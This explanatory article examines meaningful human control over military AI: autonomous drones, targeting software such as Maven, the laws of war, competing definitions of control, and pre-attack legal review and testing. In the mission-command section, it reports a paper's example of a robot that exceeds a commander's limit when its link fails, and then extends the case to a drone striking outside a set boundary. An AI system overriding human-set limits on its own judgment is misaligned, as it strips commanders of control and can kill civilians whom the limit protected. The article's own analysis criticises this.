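# Meaningful human control over military AI, and what makes oversight and disagreement real

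## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and the laws of war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from ordering spare parts to sorting satellite images, but the disputed uses are closer to the use of force. Some software recommends people, vehicles and buildings to attack, and some weapons select and strike targets on their own after launch. Most governments hold that humans must stay in control of such systems, a requirement often called "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what that control consists of. The answer depends largely on how an attack comes about, which parts of it machines now perform, and what the laws of war require of the people who order it.

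### The steps of an attack

An attack comes late in a longer process that militaries call targeting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several published doctrines into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set the goals. Their staff identify and list targets and match each one with a means of attack. A unit then carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

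Attacking a single target involves six steps. Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. Somebody has to notice the truck (find), establish that it belongs to the enemy and carries ammunition (identify), rank it against other possible targets and choose a weapon for it (select), authorise the attack (approve), fire (strike), and check afterwards what the weapon hit (assess). The steps overlap, and a unit may repeat some of them several times before it fires.

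Software now does part of the work at most of these steps. Computer-vision programs recognise and mark objects in images, such as the truck in the video. Other programs flag people whose behaviour resembles that of suspected fighters. Ranking programs put the candidates in order and propose a weapon for each. During the strike, software can track the target or steer the weapon over the last stretch, and afterwards it can help to estimate the damage. Blanchard and Bruun find that AI support is still mostly an aspiration in the phase where commanders set goals. Armed forces usually reserve the approval step, officially, for a person.

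Programs also differ in how much they leave to their users. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes software that organises and presents data, software that forecasts events, and software that recommends what to do. A program that draws a box around the truck leaves its user more to work out than one that ranks the truck third on a list and recommends a missile. The paper also cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. So by the time a request for approval reaches an officer, other people and their programs have already determined most of what that officer will know about the truck.

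### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it excludes even an advanced drone if a pilot steers and fires it by remote control. Some classifications include landmines, which contain no AI.

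On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who had examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone towards an area, and software on board selected the point to strike. The drone had no antennas, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), which republished the investigation in Spanish.

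Commentators disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Ruberry (2026) titled an article *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, while the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, wrote of "partial autonomy" because people had picked the general area. Under the definition above, the drone was fairly clearly autonomous because nobody chose the petrol station as its target. Picking the general area doesn't change this, since people decide where to send every autonomous weapon.

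An AI decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to people, who formally make the decision. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme for processing drone video, which had accumulated to more than four million hours by 2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the present system combines more than 150 sources of data on one screen, marks potential targets with yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines, and proposes a weapon and a munition for each target. A person then decides whether to attack.

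An error therefore leads to harm differently in each kind of system. If the software in an autonomous weapon classifies a family car as a military vehicle, the weapon attacks the car. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, somebody still has to accept the classification and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision support. The extra step is a safeguard, but its value depends on how likely the person is to notice the mistake. Both technologies raise the question of control because they move judgements from soldiers to software. Engineers make some of those judgements long before an attack, when they decide what a "military vehicle" should look like in a camera image.

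A single system can also fit more than one of these categories. The US Patriot missile-defence system has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system has to be classified by how a military uses it in a given case.

### In, on and out of the loop

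Soldiers and diplomats describe the human role with three phrases. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each engagement. A human is *on the loop* when the system can engage by itself but a person supervises and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when no person has a role after activation.

A Patriot operator in manual mode is in the loop, while one who supervises the same battery in auto-fire mode, ready to override it, is on the loop. Nobody was in or on the loop in Zaporizhzhia, or with later versions of the Russian V2U drone, which McAuliffe notes had no hardware for communicating with an operator.

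The Telegraph India's *'No way without AI'* describes a Ukrainian drone pilot, call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Jamming cuts the radio link to many drones before they arrive, so Mex's drone locks on to the image of a target the pilot has marked and keeps flying towards it after contact ends. Mex chose the target, which puts a human in the loop. But if civilians had walked up to the vehicle in the final seconds, a pilot without a link could not have called the drone off. The Ukrainian government says a human must make every decision to strike, and this drone meets that standard. Whether a decision made before the link fails gives enough human control depends on what can change on the ground before impact.

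### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, already applies to all of these systems. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states that have not joined the protocol, as customary law. Three of these rules matter most here.

**Distinction** means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A tank is clearly a military objective, but a house is a civilian object until, for example, a headquarters staff moves in, and then its status depends on what people are doing inside. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over this law, gives the example of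 software trained to spot temporary command posts. If the training data underrepresents local religious customs, the software may classify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the place and sometimes of the dates of religious observances. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, and banning those that target people directly.

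**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule hardly matters for an ammunition truck on an empty road, but if the truck is parked beside a block of flats, a commander has to judge how much destroying it that day is worth and how many residents are at home. Software can help estimate how many people are inside the blast radius, but it has no unit for measuring the military advantage, and the law does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies.

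The rule of **precautions in attack** requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. A commander who learns that the workers in an arms factory go home at six may have to delay the attack until seven. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs, so an ambushed platoon has to check less than a planning staff with a week to prepare. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that shortens its own checking time by adopting faster software cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's interpretation, but it is hard to fault, because a rule that attackers could avoid by hurrying would protect very few people.

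The user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements before activating it, and they have to remain correct until it strikes. That is plausible for a few minutes over open sea, but much less so for an hour over a city. With decision-support software, the user makes the judgements later and can take in fresh information, but sees the battlefield largely through what the software has filtered and highlighted.

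### Who answers for an unlawful attack

People and states remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, and governments have accepted in UN talks that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. A soldier who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, and so does an officer who orders the attack. Commanders are also liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take the steps in their power to prevent or punish them.

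These rules leave no formal gap, but they can be hard to apply. Criminal liability usually requires intent, or in some courts recklessness, and an operator who sent a drone towards an industrial district may not have thought about a petrol station there. Blanchard and Bruun name two further obstacles. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system produced a given output (the black-box problem), and the result may reflect choices by designers, data suppliers, testers, commanders and operators, none of whom made the fatal choice alone. A state's own responsibility does not depend on finding one guilty person, so it is easier to establish in such cases, at least in principle. With decision-support software, the officer who approved the strike can be identified, but may have had no real opportunity to judge it.

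### How widely armed forces use these systems

Targeting software is now ordinary equipment in the US military. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. The user counts are rough. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the sources are probably counting different things, but nobody disputes that the number is growing. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and British forces tested their own targeting network, Asgard, in Estonia the same year.

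Autonomous weapons are spreading mainly through the war in Ukraine, where jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that need no radio link. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones, launched towards a rough area over 100 miles away, identify and track military targets on their own. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. However, automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to Rob Lee, an American military analyst quoted via the BBC in *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (UNN, 2026).

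Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian armies has reliable totals for the AI-guided drones used in the war. McAuliffe judges that they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used, and public evidence often doesn't show how much a human did in a particular attack. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027, even though his country benefits from AI-guided drones.

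### Present without deciding

Questions about human control apply to decision-support software as well as drones, because a person's participation does not by itself amount to control. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human in or on the loop guarantees no particular quality of involvement, and that people in fast-moving operations may become rubber stamps, approving without real examination. Blanchard and Bruun explain that recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them, and that people tend to trust a machine's output over their own reasoning, which is known as automation bias. The operator drifts into passive approval, and the software then functions in practice as an autonomous weapon.

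The "loop" terms can also understate human control. Suppose an officer confirms that no airliner is due, then switches a missile-defence battery to auto-fire for ten minutes over water. The officer approves no individual shot but has already decided nearly everything that affects who might die.

In the example of the truck under the trees, the strike request appears on an officer's screen with the yellow box already drawn and the munition already chosen. Forty more requests are waiting behind it. The officer has not seen the original video, does not know why the software marked this truck, and has perhaps half a minute to decide. The officer clicks "approve". A human was in the loop and the order carries a name, but the same truck would have been hit if the software had fired by itself.

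## What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners against autonomous weapons needed a phrase that would rule out cases like the officer who approves a strike on the truck without being able to judge it. In 2013 Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament organisation Article 36, proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks". He required that the people involved have adequate information about the situation, that a human operator take a positive step to begin the attack, and that those who plan and carry it out be accountable. Heather Roff, a researcher who developed the idea with Moyes from 2014, tells this history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024).

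Article 36 took the phrase "meaningful human control" to a UN meeting of experts in 2014. According to *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), the organisation argued there that law and military practice already assume human control over when, where and how weapons are used. It deliberately left much of the rest open. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a ban.

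### Four elements and one attack at a time

Moyes and Roff's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) gave diplomats a fuller account. It started from the premises that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't in control either. States still had to negotiate everything between those two cases, and the word "meaningful" was mostly a sign of that unfinished work.

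Their account has four elements, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a brigade uses a loitering munition to attack rocket launchers in a valley. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The drone should do in the valley what its tests led people to expect, and if it breaks, it should fail harmlessly, say by crashing in an empty field. Its users should be able to find out why it picked a certain vehicle. Predictability depends partly on the place, because software that behaves as expected over desert may not do so over a town.

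The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. For example, the officer who sends out the drone should know that it recognises launchers by their shape, and that a farm in the valley keeps lorries of a similar shape.

Meaningful human control also requires timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. The officer has to launch the drone while the information is still fresh, and there has to be some way to stop it afterwards. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another machine or process may intervene when a system is very fast.

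Finally, there must be accountability to a certain standard. Identifiable people, and the organisations that build and field the weapon, must know beforehand that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Roff and Moyes apply all this to each individual attack. Additional Protocol I places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a person must make the legal judgements for each attack, at the level of the unit that fights. A general's order to clear the province of launchers doesn't count as control over each strike that follows, so a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They worried that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack" until one decision covered a whole campaign, and an army could then claim to obey the law while hardly anyone applied it.

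They admit that nobody has defined the limits of a single attack. Striking six launchers parked together in one valley could reasonably count as one attack. Striking six launchers scattered over a province, as the drone finds them over a day, looks more like six, but no rule sets the distance or the number of hours at which the answer changes. They also don't say how much predictability or information is enough, which they regard as a political choice.

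### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

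They call the condition about reasons *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it has to do so robustly, so that it would have acted differently if the facts had been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A drone that recognises launchers by the mud around them would have the same defect, even if it made no mistakes in testing.

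*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because the crash resulted from an earlier decision to drink.

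The following strike by the brigade's drone satisfies tracking. The manufacturer tested the software for months over farmland like the valley's, and the records show that it identifies launchers by their own features and holds fire when anybody comes within 200 metres. One morning the drone finds a launcher by the road, waits for a tractor to pass, and destroys the launcher with nobody else near. If the tractor had stopped, the drone would have kept circling.

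But the engineers who understand the software think of themselves as suppliers of a part, and believe that whatever the drone hits is the army's business. The officer who launched it accepts full responsibility, but has had half a day's training and believes that the drone can tell soldiers from civilians, when it can only detect people. Nobody involved both understands the drone and regards its actions as their own, so the strike fails tracing, although it went perfectly. The harm may come later, when the officer sends the drone over a town, trusting it to avoid civilians, and no engineer feels entitled to object. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing as a way to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent the accident, as well as a way to find somebody to blame.

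Their definition is looser than their examples, though. It requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" that others may blame them. The engineers surely could have understood that with a little thought. Read literally, the condition is easy to satisfy, and it is useful only if it concerns what people actually know and accept.

A strike can also satisfy both conditions and still be a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, which are bad ones, and responsibility can be traced to the commander. Meaningful human control, as they define it, is therefore necessary for acceptable use but doesn't guarantee it. The definition also leaves room to argue about whose reasons are "relevant", and Veluwenkamp (2022),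 in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to clear up an ambiguity in this line of work so that designers can apply it.

They are more permissive than Roff and Moyes on one practical point. Tracing can end at a designer or a distant commander, so no human has to make a decision close to the moment of each attack. But they doubt that commanders today know enough. Before launch, a commander would have to weigh, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance of switching it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with the software. Commanders may be unable to do all this even if an official procedure requires it.

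### Five levels of control

Both accounts describe what control is like without stating how much of it a given weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think the amount must vary by weapon. They consider the Dutch government's position too lax because it accepted human decisions at the planning stage as sufficient. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict because it would cover weapons that hardly anyone objects to, such as guns and missiles that shoot down incoming shells.

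What stays constant in their model is the purpose of the human. People have to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, they have to be in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible, and the decision to kill has to be a moral agent's and not a machine's. Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the software and the person do | When the model allows it |
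|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | By agreed exception, for targets that people chose at the planning stage, or in places without civilians such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons against objects with nobody inside |
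| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the decision is still clearly a person's |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Any less human control needs an international agreement, written as an if-then rule that specifies what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. For instance, level 4 is enough if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a well-ordered setting. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, learned behaviour or swarming, require more human control.

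Several weapons can be placed clearly on the scale. The Ukrainian drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has marked is at level 1, even though nobody can recall it, because the pilot chose the tank. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is at level 5. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode could qualify for an exception against missiles, but not against aircraft with crews. If the scale is applied to targeting software, the officer with the truck on the screen is only at level 3, because the program selected the target and the officer approves it. The truck is a target of opportunity that no planner chose beforehand, so this model would prohibit the strike.

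The hardest cases lie between levels 1 and 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count a salvo of missiles that divide up a line of tanks among themselves as level 1, because a person picked out the line. The British Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box" that an operator has drawn on the map, and in that case they think the missile selects the targets. An early Brimstone that worked only in this way didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets by laser.

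A model this strict requires a lot of diplomacy because it forbids whatever states haven't agreed to allow. Israel's Iron Dome would be unlawful until other governments accepted an exception for it, and some might refuse. The ICRC's 2021 proposal is easier to accept because it would ban only weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable by design, and permit the rest under conditions. Another weakness of the strict model is that its numbered levels show only who does what, so a person at level 2 may choose blindly between two bad suggestions. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties to train operators and to design software that can give reasons for its choices, but control then depends mostly on the quality of the human involvement, which no scale of this kind measures.

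### Judgment, agency and command

The United States has never accepted the word "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2024 the US government told the UN that machines should above all carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

Judgment in this sense can end before the weapon is launched. For example, a commander might conclude, on good intelligence, that the only radars in a stretch of desert belong to the enemy, and launch a weapon that will hunt them for nine hours with no radio link. The US wording permits this if that much judgment is appropriate to the case and the weapon has passed the Pentagon's reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it, and so would Roff and Moyes once the weapon went on to a second attack by itself. It is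 hard to think of a weapon that the US wording excludes but the others would allow.

Roff nevertheless thinks that the two phrases amount to the same thing. In the essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff points out that the Pentagon's manual on the law of war places legal duties on persons, never on weapons, and that US doctrine already requires units to carry out authorised orders and forbids anyone to use a weapon without authority. Roff argues that "control" has always meant rules and processes of that kind, since nobody has physical control over an arrow once it is in the air. Roff is right about the word, but the two phrases coincide in practice only if "appropriate" always includes a fresh human judgment for each attack, and the US phrase does not guarantee that.

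Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, prefers the term "human agency", which the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) defines as the ability to make choices and act. Bode argues that AI seldom replaces soldiers but works alongside them, so people and machines share the ability to choose, and how the military arranges the work affects how much each has. In notes for a UN meeting in June 2026, Bode (2026) treated agency as a neglected dimension of human judgment and control, so the term is meant more to deepen those older ones than to replace them.

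The officer with the truck on the screen lacks agency, a real ability to choose. But ability comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't set a minimum. A government could use it to judge one arrangement worse than another, but the definition wouldn't by itself forbid even the nine-hour radar hunt. The idea is probably most useful as a guide to design and training, which is how Bode's research group has been developing it. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues) extends it across a system's whole life cycle, and *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) offers a toolkit for policymakers, developers and users.

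Other researchers want less emphasis on control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then restrict them until somebody can supervise every move. Radio links fail under jamming, and an army that waits for human confirmation loses the speed it bought the machine for. The paper proposes treating the machine more like a junior officer under "mission command", a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest.

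Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the robot to report back if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only good detour would add 7 percent. The robot messages the commander, but the message doesn't arrive. The robot takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall intention was to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues think a good subordinate would behave as the robot did.

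This is a sensible way to run an ambulance, but the same freedom would be a problem in the drone in the valley. The officer has told the drone to strike only within 100 metres of the road, because there are farmhouses further out. A launcher drives 150 metres from the road, the link is down, and the officer's overall intention was to destroy launchers. "Command" would seem to permit the strike if the drone weighs the limit as the robot weighed the 5 percent. Every account of control discussed so far would forbid it, with good reason, because the limit may have been what made the attack lawful. Hepworth and colleagues insist on testing, certification and guardrails, but their example doesn't settle which limits a machine may relax.

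They also reject a narrower kind of control than Roff and Moyes proposed. They define control as direct oversight of a system, with the ability to intervene, whereas Roff's essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes it as the rules and institutions by which people manage force. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, also meant something stricter by it. Devitt modelled it on the directives in which patients state in advance what treatment they will accept, so the machine would act only within well-defined instructions.

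### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Meaningful human control has been defined in so many ways that the phrase may not settle anything. The legal scholar Brian Cox, whom DiNapoli quotes, finds it too imprecise to serve as a standard that weapons must meet. Roff, who helped to write the standard, complained in 2024 about "sliding goal posts" and saw little gain in clarity after ten years. Two governments could both endorse meaningful human control while one means a person who approves each shot and the other means an engineer who tested the software years ago.

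Defenders say the phrase's openness made it possible for states to discuss the matter at all. Before the phrase caught on, much of the argument was about what "autonomous" means, and governments had incompatible answers. The British defence ministry reserved the word for machines that understand "higher level intent", which no existing weapon does, so by that definition there was nothing to regulate yet. The American definition covered everything that selects and engages targets after activation, including simple defensive guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that asking how much control people should keep over any weapon avoided this dispute and was a question diplomats without technical training could follow.

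That explains well why the phrase succeeded, but a phrase that is excellent for opening negotiations can still be useless as a rule. The better defence is that law often relies on loose terms. Charlie Trumbull, a law professor, notes that the laws of war are full of terms like "all feasible precautions", which states accept partly because they are loose, and which acquire a meaning through practice. DiNapoli compares the phrase to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which judges have applied for generations.

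The comparison with negligence law holds only if a suitable body decides what the words mean. In negligence cases, a court does this after hearing both sides, and it gives its reasons. With weapons, the armies that buy them define the words through their own practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, studied the effects of this practice so far, starting with air-defence systems, which 89 states operate. Designers have automated these systems since the 1960s because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. Operators went from running the system to watching it, often with a few seconds to object, and states came to treat this as normal. Bode concludes that states have quietly accepted a reduced human role while still speaking of humans in or on the loop.

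Manufacturers can also exploit loose wording. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack people without human control, STM replied that an operator carries out the weapon's missions in full.

The phrase alone is therefore too vague to test a weapon with. It does exclude the two extremes that Roff and Moyes began with, the machine that nobody controls and the person who presses a button when a light comes on, and this already rules out some real practices. Anything beyond that depends on adding the four elements, the rule of one judgment per attack, or a scale with a default. These additions are precise enough to argue about in a particular case, but states have not agreed on them. The UN drafts of 2025 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement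 and control", which is at least as vague.

### One standard for the Pentagon

DiNapoli, who writes from within the US Army's legal branch, proposes that the Department of Defense adopt meaningful human control for all AI that helps to develop, select or engage targets, but not for AI used in personnel, finance or logistics. DiNapoli also wants the department to stop talking about loops, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how one defines the process. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping the right distance.

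The strongest reason for the proposal is that the Pentagon's directive covers weapons but expressly excludes other systems. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army linked three programs. The first gathered sensor data, the second recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third matched targets with weapons. Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, has pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply to them.

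DiNapoli calls control meaningful when "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do so when they design and test the system, when they operate it, and when they supervise it. Less involvement at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli compares this with a father at the end of a park path, who can rely on a word to his own child because he has spent years raising him, but has to grab the hand of the neighbour's child. DiNapoli argues that the department already follows this standard in practice, since it tests, trains and supervises, and that it could gain influence abroad by saying so.

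This version does not require that humans be able to intervene. DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions, by Article 36, the ICRC, a committee of robotics experts and a Washington think tank, and all except the think tank's require some means of intervening. DiNapoli drops the requirement as out of line with what states do, since at least 30 of them had defensive systems that leave little or no time to intervene. But this treats the same practice that worries Bode as the standard for what is acceptable.

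DiNapoli also treats responsibility differently from the theory of tracing. He imagines a commander who sends a drone after a man aged thirty to forty in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If the area was full of blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly to blame. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the blame may lie with the designers and testers. If it could never tell the colours apart and the commander didn't know, the blame perhaps lies with whoever trained the operators. DiNapoli assumes that the state had meaningful human control and asks only who is responsible for the death. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the state may not have had that control in the last case, unless somebody else both understood the drone's limits and accepted responsibility for what it did.

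The biggest disagreement is over whether a weapon's design can provide meaningful human control. DiNapoli accepts that it can for a gun that shoots down incoming rockets by itself, because engineers put their judgment about what counts as a threat into its code. That seems reasonable for rockets, which look much the same on any day and have nobody inside. Roff and Moyes, however, insist that someone close to the fighting make a legal judgment about each attack, and the drone over the valley shows why. The engineers could teach it what a launcher looks like, but they couldn't know that a family would be harvesting next to one on a particular morning.

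## Control set before an attack: reviews, testing and mission limits

Engineers, lawyers, testers, officials and commanders make many decisions about an attack before it begins. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, international law scholar Lena Trabucco illustrates this with a hypothetical strike. A Reaper drone detects enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach a residential district in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six civilians.

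Trabucco thinks other people had already made decisions that mattered at least as much as the operator's, so public discussion would address the wrong question by focusing on whether the operator had meaningful control. A designer built the drone to fire when nobody replied, although silence could as easily have meant "no". A campaign planner sent it to the area and authorised it to strike in remote places, apparently without deciding how far from houses counted as remote.

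Trabucco looks for control across a weapon's whole life cycle, from design through operational planning to the engagement. Bode and colleagues start earlier, before anyone decides to develop the system, and continue through the review after its use. Spreading control across these stages helps only if the people at each one know enough to decide well. It also creates a risk that everyone will assume someone else exercised control.

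### Design

Developers choose the training data and learning method for a weapon's software, and what operators will see on the screen, usually long before anyone knows where the army will use the weapon. If their pictures of lorries all come from motorways, the software may do badly with lorries in a farming valley, and nobody will find that weakness by reading the code.

In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco points out that these choices have legal consequences, because software trained on unrepresentative data may repeatedly misidentify targets. If lawyers join the project late, engineers will in effect have already made decisions about the laws of war.

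Some of those decisions look purely technical. Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and somebody has to set the minimum score at which the drone attacks. A higher threshold spares more farm lorries but lets more launchers escape. Whoever sets it, perhaps in a settings file that no commander reads, decides how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy a launcher. Screen design matters too. An operator told that a target is 95 percent likely to be an enemy may react differently from one told that there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, though the two messages contain the same information.

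### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers carry out this review, and the state does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

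The lawyers judge the weapon and its intended uses, so they can't approve any particular strike. For the brigade's drone that hunts rocket launchers, they would read the test results and the maker's description, and might find it lawful over a desert but not over farmland where lorries are shaped like launchers. That condition protects the farmers only if the officer who launches the drone knows about it. The finding can also go out of date, because new training data may change what the drone attacks without changing its casing or name. Trabucco wants commanders to arrange a new legal review after a substantial change to a system.

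Governments are also pressing their reviewers to work faster. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

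Ten days may be enough to review a net gun or a jammer, and a base under drone attack has good reason to want a quick answer. But if only a refusal needs a signed justification, a reviewer in doubt has a reason to approve. The memorandum doesn't cover weapons that hunt vehicles or people, for which the same incentive would be much more dangerous.

### Testing

Testers find out how often a weapon makes mistakes under the conditions they thought to try. Showing that mistakes are rare takes a lot of testing. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a launcher, testers would have to show it about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a single mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to vehicles, weather and landscapes like those in the test. An enemy who learns how the drone recognises launchers will disguise them, and Trabucco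 notes that no testing can predict every outcome against an opponent who adapts.

In the United States, fewer people now do this work independently of the programmes that build the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The division that teaches project teams the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI is also short of staff. It has been allowed to hire ten people since 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

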